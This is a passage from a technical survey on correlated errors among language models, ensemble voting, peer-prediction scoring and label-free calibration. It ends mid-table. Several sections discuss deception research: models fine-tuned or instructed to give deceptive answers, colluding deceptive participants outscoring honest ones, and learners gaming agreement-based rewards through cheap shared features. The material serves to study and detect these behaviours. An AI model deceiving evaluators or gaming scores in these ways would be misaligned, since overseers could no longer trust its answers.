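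On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tested it, although the runners had written their own prompts, so more samples would not have fixed these errors. Part of the agreement between models also had nothing to do with the content of the answers, because two models that prefer the same option positions would tend to agree whatever the question. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 56% of them. The models also chose the last option too rarely, whatever it contained.

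Ding then gave 48 of the GPQA questions to three Claude models from Anthropic.

| Model, on GPQA | Wrong when self-agreement is at least 80% | Rank correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

Opus, the largest of the three, repeated itself the most but was less accurate than Sonnet. Models from different companies also made the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, where chance would give about five. GPT-4.1 and Haiku chose the same wrong option on ten of 15, again about twice the chance rate. GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on six of 12, which was not statistically significantly above chance.

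The runners may have exchanged code, and they didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version, and GPT-4.1's answers again matched each other more often than the mini model's did, at the same accuracy. The Claude test used only ten samples per question, so its figures are rough. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and had no training in extended reasoning, so 48% is not an estimate of the error rate for current models. But it is probably still true that when a model gives the same answer to a question nearly every time, its consistency is little help in telling which answers are right.

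### Nine judges, about two votes

Correlated errors reduce the value of each additional learner. Suppose $n$ learners have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r].$$

With $m$ independent learners it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

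$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For nine judges with $r = 0.44$, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.44 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven developers to choose the better of two responses on 1,000 examples. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of those 1,000 examples, while fewer than one such example would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the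 same individual error patterns.

The formula doesn't distinguish between a shared misconception and a question that is simply hard for everyone. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing each person's answer independently from the real answers to that question. These panels had only four to six effective votes, because some questions divided people more than others. Hard questions therefore explain part of the loss, but not most of it, since shuffling the models' errors among questions of similar difficulty reduced the correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. On the sentence task, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and many of the examples were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the majority was not always clearly wrong. But the correlation was no lower on the task of choosing between responses, which had definite answers.

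Choosing models from different developers helped very little. The most correlated pair on the sentence task was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge per developer was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviations of a Claude and a Gemini model on 62 tasks, while the other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. A low correlation between two models on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that they are independent on another.

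Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene procedure, which assumes that judges make mistakes independently, although these judges do not. It lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the sentence task and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on a related one.

Using different models is still better than sampling one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured error correlations of 0.68 between samples of the same model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula, four samples of one model count as 1.3 independent votes, and four models from different families count as 1.7. Even unlimited samples of one model would count as only 1.5.

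### What a vote can recover

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, which counts pairs of models. It seems to be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it would be high even by chance on questions that only two or three models missed.

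Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help seems too strong. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone without marked answers wouldn't know which model was best, so the vote would be a reasonable choice. The result does show that a large panel can be less reliable than one of its members.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three learners are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. The correlations are then zero, and the formula gives three full votes. All three learners could still fail together on 25% of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the others. It is also possible that all three never fail on the same question, with exactly two failing on 75% of the questions and none failing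 on the rest.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the group failures directly. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it is more current than the studies above. On 330 mathematics problems with open answers, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to one model, could therefore score above 94.8% on these problems. Because the 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 failures, its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few wrong reference answers among those 17 would also affect the estimate.

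The format of the questions made a large difference. On multiple-choice GPQA questions, Chen found none that every model missed. When 79 of the questions had to be answered without options, every model missed ten. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right letter even if none can produce the answer. Multiple-choice tests, on which most of the evidence in this field rests, may therefore hide how often models fail together. (Five language models graded the open answers, and they may share errors as well.)

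Models that are all wrong may still disagree, so for estimating confidence, how often they give the same wrong answer matters more than how often they all fail. Liu measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. The rate was 0.4% on MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems), 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro. The shared wrong answers on GPQA often came from a convention that all the models applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

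### Where agreement remains useful

Agreement still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, Liu's four models all gave the same answer on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Kohli's nine judges were right on 91% of the examples where they all agreed and on 63% of the rest.

Agreement is a much less dependable guide to the absolute level of accuracy. Unanimous answers from Liu's panel were right only 77% of the time on GPQA, a figure based on about 26 questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 37%, which is surprisingly low for these models, so something in the set-up may have lowered their scores. Even so, unanimous answers can be right 99% or 70% of the time depending on the subject, and a user can't tell which from the votes alone. Turning agreement into calibrated confidence would require some marked answers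 from each subject.

Self-agreement is most useful when it isn't close to its maximum. GPT-4.1 mini's self-agreement varied more than GPT-4.1's, and it had a higher rank correlation with correctness on both of Ding's tests. Self-agreement can also save computation, even where it is a poor reason to trust an answer. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, which used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

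### Detecting shared errors with and without labels

Calculating the error correlations, the effective number of votes and the rates of joint failure requires marked answers. The correlation between the models' votes doesn't require them, but it is not a substitute for the correlation between their errors, because models that are usually right usually agree. Two learners with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.9 on balanced yes/no questions have votes with a correlation of 0.64. Using that figure as the error correlation would make nine such learners count as 1.5 votes instead of nine.

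Disagreement between models can be measured without labels, but it does not reveal the error they all share. Model $m$'s numerical output can be written as $y + c + e_m$, where $y$ is the truth, $c$ is an error common to all the models and $e_m$ is the model's own error. The difference between two outputs is $e_1 - e_2$, which does not depend on $c$. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) makes this argument for models that extract information from company filings, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes it for panels of judges. The shared error can be large. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the simulators.

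Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human annotations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge claims and their opposites, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed lower limit on their false agreement, the rate at which both accept a false claim.

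This limit misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower limit is possible from the verdicts alone. On three of their data sets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false. The lower limit based on contradictions was only 2–11%. A model trained to be consistent would contradict itself less, so the check would find fewer errors even if the model were no more accurate.

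With labels, they split false agreement into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. This helps explain the results of Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose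 slightly. A more accurate second model may be a better choice than a more different one.

They also trained a detector to find false claims that both models had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64–0.66 on new data sets, where labels are most likely to be missing. Using both models' internal states worked no better than using one model's. An ordinary probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.90, so there was no sign that shared errors leave a trace that other errors don't.

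Another approach that needs no marked answers looks for models that are likely to fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much structure two answers shared by how much space the program saved when it compressed them together, correcting for length and how often each character occurs. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, though the relationship was weak (an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Groups of five models chosen for low shared structure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method can help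 someone choose a group without marked answers, but it doesn't estimate how often the group will be wrong.

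## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Learners rewarded for agreeing can earn the reward by all giving the same answer every time. Peer prediction is meant to prevent this. It scores an answer by how much it helps predict others' answers, so an answer that everyone always gives earns nothing. Economists developed the idea for product reviews and student essays, where nobody has an answer key. Researchers have since used it to evaluate and train language models.

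### Rewarding a prediction instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; final version 2005). They start by pointing out that rewarding agreement can encourage lying. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If the buyer is rewarded for matching the next review, they can expect a larger reward for falsely reporting a good experience.

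In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. After a bad experience, the chance that another rater will have a good one is 0.54, so a rater who is rewarded for matching the other's report has an incentive to falsely report a good experience.

The method turns each report into a forecast of what another rater will report. A report of a bad experience becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 54% chance of reporting a good one, and a report of a good experience raises that chance to 71%. A proper scoring rule then compares the forecast with the other rater's actual report. If the reward is the log score (the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual report, so higher is better), a rater who had a bad experience expects −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for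 reporting a good one instead. The honest report has the higher expected score because it produces the forecast that the rater believes.

This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by changing their own reports while the others stay honest. A group might still gain by changing their reports together. The organiser also has to know the probabilities in the example, or the forecasts will be wrong.

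Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, works without that knowledge. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts, one for accurate predictions and one for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part equals $\ln(x/y)$, where $x$ is the share of the group that gives the answer and $y$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it.

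Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predicted, on average, that 75% would say so. "Yes" then scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 and "no" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The correct answer is "no", because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can guess that many others don't, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Prelec and two co-authors later used the same idea to choose the answer that was more popular than predicted. MIT News reported that this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests that ranged from state capitals to skin diagnoses.

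The serum can therefore overrule a wrong majority without labels, but only if some learners know the right answer and also know that it is unpopular. If every learner has the same misconception, nobody will predict the disagreement. The original version also needs infinitely many participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Later versions work for small groups.

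### Pointwise mutual information

Most recent work measures how well one answer predicts another with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} = \ln\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}.$$

PMI is positive if seeing $a$ makes $b$ more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes $b$ less likely. Its average over all pairs of answers is the mutual information, which is never negative. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

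Suppose two learners each hold a yes/no signal about every question. The signals match 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally common. Both signals are then yes on 40% of the questions and both no on another 40%, while each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs on 10%. If the signals were unrelated, each combination would occur on 25%. A match therefore has a PMI of ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.470, and a mismatch has a PMI of ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.916. If both learners report honestly, they score 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats on average.

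| What both learners report | Agreement | Agreement minus chance agreement | Average PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own signals | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.193 |
| Always "yes" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Their signals with yes and no swapped | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.193 |
| An irrelevant yes/no feature that both can see | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The middle column of scores uses a simpler measure related to PMI, which subtracts how often the learners' answers to different questions match. Both measures give constant answers a score of zero. A learner that says "yes" every time while the other is honest scores below zero, because the score is still calculated as if both were honest. Half of its answers match the other learner's, and its average score is −0.22. A learner that swaps yes and no while the other stays honest averages −0.64.

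If both learners swap, however, nothing changes. Peer prediction has the same mirror-image ambiguity as estimates of accuracy from agreement.

The last row shows a more serious problem. The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of words. Both learners can observe this perfectly, so their reports always match, and each match has a PMI of ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.693. The learners therefore score more than three times as high by ignoring the question's content as by answering honestly.

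This doesn't contradict the standard incentive theorem, under which honest reporting scores at least as high as any other equilibrium, because the theorem assumes that each learner observes only the signal that the organiser wants. The theorem rests on the data processing inequality, which states that transforming a signal cannot increase its mutual information with another signal. Swapping labels and always saying "yes" are both transformations of the private signal, so neither can score higher than honesty. The number of words is a separate observation, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

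### When the highest score belongs to a correct probability

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) show in *Water from Two Rocks* that peer prediction and co-training are essentially the same problem. The two views of an item in co-training correspond to the private information of two participants in peer prediction. Their method scores probabilities instead of yes/no answers, so it applies directly to estimating confidence.

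Let $p_A(y)$ and $p_B(y)$ be the probabilities that two learners give to answer $y$, and $P(y)$ how common that answer is overall. The method measures their agreement by

$$S = \sum_y \frac{p_A(y)\,p_B(y)}{P(y)}.$$

If the learners' information is conditionally independent and both probabilities are correct, $\ln S$ is the pointwise mutual information between what the two learners observed. One version of the score averages $1 + \ln S$ over forecasts for the same question and subtracts the average of $S$ over forecasts for different questions. Honest forecasts then have an average score equal to the mutual information.

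On balanced yes/no questions, two learners that always state 50% have $S = 1$ and score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Two learners that are always certain of "yes" have $S = 2$ and score 1 + 0.693 − 2 = −0.307, so baseless certainty scores lower than admitting ignorance. The subtraction is necessary because a simpler version for a single question, which uses only $\ln S$, gives two learners that both claim to be certain of "yes" a score of 0.693. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that no scheme can prevent this with one question. With several questions in random order, the learners can't arrange in advance which answer to pretend to know.

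The score is provably highest when both learners state the correct probability of each answer given what they have observed. If the learners' views are conditionally independent and only one candidate for the truth fits their joint statistics, every other forecast scores lower, except one that swaps the answers' names. Knowing how common each answer is, or having a few labelled examples, can show which name belongs to which answer. Correct probabilities are calibrated, so under these conditions a group could learn calibrated confidence with almost no labels.

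Two yes/no signals that match 80% of the time don't meet the second condition, because with only two learners, many pairs of accuracies can produce the same rate of agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck expect a unique solution to be more likely when the views can take many values and the question has few possible answers. They leave open how much data and computation it would take to find the best forecasts.

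Conditional independence also justifies combining the two forecasts by multiplying them, dividing by $P(y)$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. On questions with two equally likely answers, two forecasts of 0.8 become 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If both learners took their 0.8 from the same source, the combined confidence should still be 0.8.

Their example of a failure is forecasting whether start-ups will succeed. If both views include the sex of the chief executive, and this has no bearing on success, the views are no longer conditionally independent. They concede that no scheme of this kind can avoid paying two sexist forecasters for their prejudice.

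### Cheap signals that everyone can see

Gao and colleagues made this objection in general form two years earlier. They give the example of students grading one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. Students who grade by length will agree with one another more often than students who read carefully.

For every scheme that uses only the participants' reports and no prior information about how their signals are distributed, there are situations where honesty isn't the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. If the careful signal takes effort and the other doesn't, there are also situations where everyone is better off reporting the effortless one. The proof takes two kinds of signal that the scheme can elicit and lets the effortless one be whichever pays at least as well as the other. The scheme receives only reports,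 so it cannot detect which kind its designer wanted.

For language models, the low-effort signal could be a preference for certain option positions, a stock phrase or a popular misconception. A written answer can convey both this signal and the real one. If the feature in the example were unrelated to the learners' real signals, an answer that conveyed both would score 0.193 + 0.693 = 0.886 nats.

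Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people coordinate like this. Gao and colleagues describe some studies in which participants reported truthfully and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. But a language model doesn't need to plan collusion, because training can gradually strengthen shared features if they raise the score.

One reply is to remove the shared feature from one of the views, which only works if someone has noticed it. Gao and colleagues propose spot checks instead. With some probability, the organiser gets a trusted evaluation and rewards agreement with it. Otherwise the participant gets a fixed payment. Careful work is then the best choice whatever the others do, provided that

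$$\text{probability of a check} \times \text{extra reward for careful work when checked} \ge \text{cost of careful work}.$$

If careful work earns 0.3 more when checked and takes effort worth 0.03, the organiser needs to check 10% of the answers. Replacing the fixed payment for unchecked answers with peer prediction did not reduce the number of checks needed under any of the published schemes analysed. With peer prediction, a participant who stops copying the others gives up the reward for matching them, whereas the fixed payment would stay the same.

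A scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues keeps peer prediction but arranges the students in a tree. It checks the top layer against trusted evaluations and uses peer prediction for the layers below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the incentives at the top are strong enough. Neither remedy is label-free, and both fail if the trusted evaluator has the same misconception as the participants.

### A small model scores larger ones

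Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source and one is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without access to the source's answer. The source earns the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is an estimate of PMI. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source's total over all targets $t$ and experts $j$ is

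$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_t \sum_j \bigl[\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t)\bigr].$$

To get the first probability, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. They calculate how likely the expert would be to write the target's exact answer, without requiring it to solve the problem. The score is based on the idea that a model that solves a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, so its answer helps to predict wrong answers as well as right ones.

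Their first theorem applies the standard incentive result to this setting. If all participants and experts agree on the joint probabilities of the participants' private answers (a shared prior), honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof only covers reports that are functions of a participant's one private answer, so the objection about low-effort signals still fully applies. "Honest" here means giving the answer the model holds, even if that answer is a misconception it has picked up.

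The second theorem drops the shared prior, which is unrealistic for models with different training data. It assumes instead that the priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from one distribution. Honest reporting is then an approximate equilibrium, in which deviating gains at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$ if the numbers of participants $n$ and experts $m$ satisfy

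$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits the PMI between two participants' answers, and $L_0$ limits how much two priors can differ. For a question with four options, setting $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it gives about 1.6 million. The main experiments used up to four participants and often a single expert, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them. A smaller pool may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A larger pool also doesn't help with a bias that most of the models share.

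The experiments are more encouraging, at least for catching deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subjects, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers built 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than choosing the pairs by a model judge's ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

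In this experiment, three of the four participants were honest, and the score had to distinguish their answers from deliberately false ones. The method repaired a model that had learned to deceive, but the same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, and there is no sign that it made them more truthful.

In a separate test, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were over 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues call this inverse scaling. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size. The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can already predict the target's answer from the question, so the source's answer adds little. A weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and gets a much lower score.

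The pattern has exceptions. With one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy a higher score on 80% of the questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter expert on 74%.

Telling correct answers from incorrect ones is harder than detecting deception, because most wrong answers are honest mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5–8 billion parameters.

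| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best value for peer prediction corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6 if about half of the answers are right. With the largest expert, answers with higher scores were less likely to be correct. The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but this can't be the main reason. If half of the answers were right and normally distributed scores perfectly separated them from the wrong ones, the correlation would be about 0.8. The comparison also can't explain the negative correlations.

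Scores averaged over a whole subject appear to track accuracy better. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall and about 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction may therefore help to compare models in some subjects, even where it is a poor guide to individual answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of labelled tasks. This makes sense because the results depend heavily on the expert, but it requires some labels.

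Collusion remains an unsolved problem, as stated in the paper. Both theorems cover only the case where a single participant deviates from honesty. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

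These experiments are also a weak test of collusion, because the deceptive copies had instructions to write convincing false answers but not instructions to agree on the same ones. Learners that share an error agree on it even without instructions.

### Training models on one another's predictions

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses PMI to set how strongly each model learns from an answer. Three small models solve a mathematics problem in turn, and each can read the earlier answers. The last answer, $y_N$, is the group's reference. The order changes at random before every epoch (one pass through all the problems), so the models take turns going last.

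For each earlier answer $y_i$ to problem $x$, the method calculates how much that answer raises the probability that the same model would give to the final answer. It then converts this PMI into a weight:

$$r_i = \ln p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \ln p_i(y_N \mid x), \qquad w_i = \text{sigmoid}(-r_i/\tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls as PMI rises. Feng and colleagues set it to 3, which gives an answer with a PMI of 6 a weight of 0.12, one with a PMI of 0 a weight of 0.5, and one with a PMI of −6 a weight of 0.88. An answer that already predicts the final answer therefore causes a smaller update than one that conflicts with it.

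Feng and colleagues describe the large updates as corrections towards the final answer, but the formula for the training loss doesn't seem to match that description. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, so a larger weight makes it more likely to repeat the answer that conflicted with the reference. Only the last model trains on the final answer, and it does so at full weight.

When the final answer is wrong, the last model learns to repeat the error. The weighting happens to help earlier models that were right, because they get a low PMI and train strongly on their own answers. But when the final answer is right, the same rule puts the most weight on wrong answers that conflicted with it. The paper describes the updates as pulling models towards the reference. If they did, a wrong reference would pull correct models towards the error. The method can't detect whether the final answer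 is right.

The paper's theory avoids this problem by assumption. It describes each model's ability by a number $s_i$ and the reliability of the group's signal by $v$, both between 0 and 1, and assumes that $v$ starts above every $s_i$. With positive constants $a$ and $b$, they change according to

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = a(1-s_i)\max(v-s_i, 0), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = b(1-v)\max_i s_i.$$

Neither quantity can ever fall, so the equations rule out a group that reinforces its own mistakes. They also predict that if any model starts with an ability above zero, $v$ rises towards 1 and every model ends up with perfect accuracy. In the experiments, however, the three models' accuracy on MATH-500-Numeric (500 competition problems with whole-number answers) ended at 24–34%.

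Feng and colleagues don't report how often the final answers were right, so the assumption that these answers beat every individual model is untested. Before training, a majority vote of the three models was right 25.8% of the time on MATH-500-Numeric, compared with 32.6% for the best single model. The last model reads the others' reasoning, so its answer could be better than a vote.

After five epochs, the method had raised the three models' average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on MATH-500-Numeric, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Models trained this way were more accurate in every comparison than models trained on their own answers or on the majority's. Some individual gains were small compared with the variation between runs, such as one model's gain of 0.9 points on the word problems, which had a standard deviation of 3.2.

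The method works, but it is less clear why. One possible reason is that the models rotate positions, so each spends about a third of its training in the last position, learning from answers it wrote after reading the others'. The models also trained, without the correct answers, on the same problems that the researchers later used to test them, so it is an open question whether the gains carry over to new problems.

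Training also reduced the generator–verifier gap by 26–40%. To measure this gap, the researchers have one model generate several answers and another pick the one it assigns the highest probability. The gap is the accuracy of the picked answers minus the accuracy of a single ordinary answer. They interpret the reduction as a sign that the models learned to produce answers their best verifiers could already recognise. The gap can also shrink because a model's answers become less varied, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a gap of zero. But accuracy also rose, so the models had not simply become more uniform.

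The gains levelled off over the five epochs. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 35.2% on MATH-500-Numeric in the third epoch and fell to 33.8% by the fifth. Feng and colleagues suggest that stopping earlier would sometimes help, but choosing the best time would require marked answers.

### From a score to a probability

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues set out to produce calibrated confidence. The first team uses its scores to rank answers and models, and the second uses its weights to control the size of training updates. A weight of 0.88 does not mean there is an 88% chance that anything is correct. PMI is not limited to values between 0 and 1, and for written answers it is a sum over many words, so its size can depend on how long the target's answer is.

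Answers with the same PMI can have very different chances of being correct. In the example with two yes/no signals, every match has a PMI of 0.470. If the learners are independent and each is right 88.7% of the time, they match on 80% of the questions, and a matching answer is correct with probability 0.887² / 0.8, or about 98%. If both signals are instead noisy readings of a feature unrelated to the truth, a matching answer is correct half the time. The reports have the same distribution in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can give the right confidence for both.

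The practical way to tell these cases apart is to use answers marked for correctness, and Platt scaling could then convert the scores into probabilities. The marked answers would have to come from the same subject and use the same expert, because a higher score can mean a better answer in one setting and a worse one in another. The resulting probabilities would be calibrated on similar questions, but with correlations as low as those for individual answers, most would be close to the average accuracy.

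Kong and Schoenebeck's method avoids the conversion because its learners state probabilities from the start. It needs only a few labels to establish which answer is which, but it requires two views that are related only through the true answer. Language models with similar training data are unlikely to provide such views. Giving the models different evidence about each question might come closer to meeting this requirement, and a labelled test set would then show whether their stated probabilities were right.

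## Using contradictions between two forecasters to correct one of them

Two forecasters can disagree so much that no set of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. If one of them is calibrated, the other must be wrong, and the size of the contradiction gives a lower bound on its calibration error. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct a model's confidence without labels. The method assumes that one forecaster, the reference model, is calibrated, but unlike most methods based on agreement, it doesn't require independent errors. The reference can be much less accurate than the model it corrects, since even a constant forecast can be calibrated.

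### Forecasts that cannot both be calibrated

In an example from the paper, two models, a stronger one and a reference, forecast whether investments will double in value. The stronger model assigns a probability of 10% to half of the investments (group A) and 70% to the other half (group B), while the reference assigns 50% to all of them. If the stronger model is calibrated, 40% of the investments will double (the average of 10% and 70%), but if the reference is calibrated, 50% will. At least one of the models is therefore miscalibrated, and we can tell this without knowing any outcomes.

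Let $Q_1$ be the stronger model's forecast, $Q_0$ the reference's forecast and $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0). Unlabelled data show how often each pair of forecasts occurs, but not $Y$. The forecasters are mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of $Q_0$, $Q_1$ and $Y$ matches those frequencies and also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q_0] = Q_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q_1] = Q_1.$$

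Mutually calibrated forecasters can still disagree, because one may have more information than the other. A reference that always predicts 50% is compatible with a model that predicts 10% for half of the cases and 90% for the rest, because the model's predictions also average 50%. But equal overall averages don't guarantee compatibility. If the reference predicted 90% and 10% for two equally large groups, A and B, and the stronger model predicted 60% and 40%, both sets of predictions would average 50% overall but contradict each other within each group.

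A person who bets against two contradictory forecasters can make a sure profit. Each bet in the table has a slightly positive average gain for the model that accepts it, according to that model's own forecast. With a forecast of 10%, for example, the stronger model would pay 0.90 a tenth of the time and receive 0.11 otherwise, an average gain of 0.009.

| Bettor's profit per investment | Value doubles | Value doesn't double |
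|---|---|---|
| Group A, bet with the stronger model | +0.90 | −0.11 |
| Group A, bet with the reference | −0.51 | +0.50 |
| **Group A, total** | **+0.39** | **+0.39** |
| Group B, bet with the stronger model | +0.30 | −0.71 |
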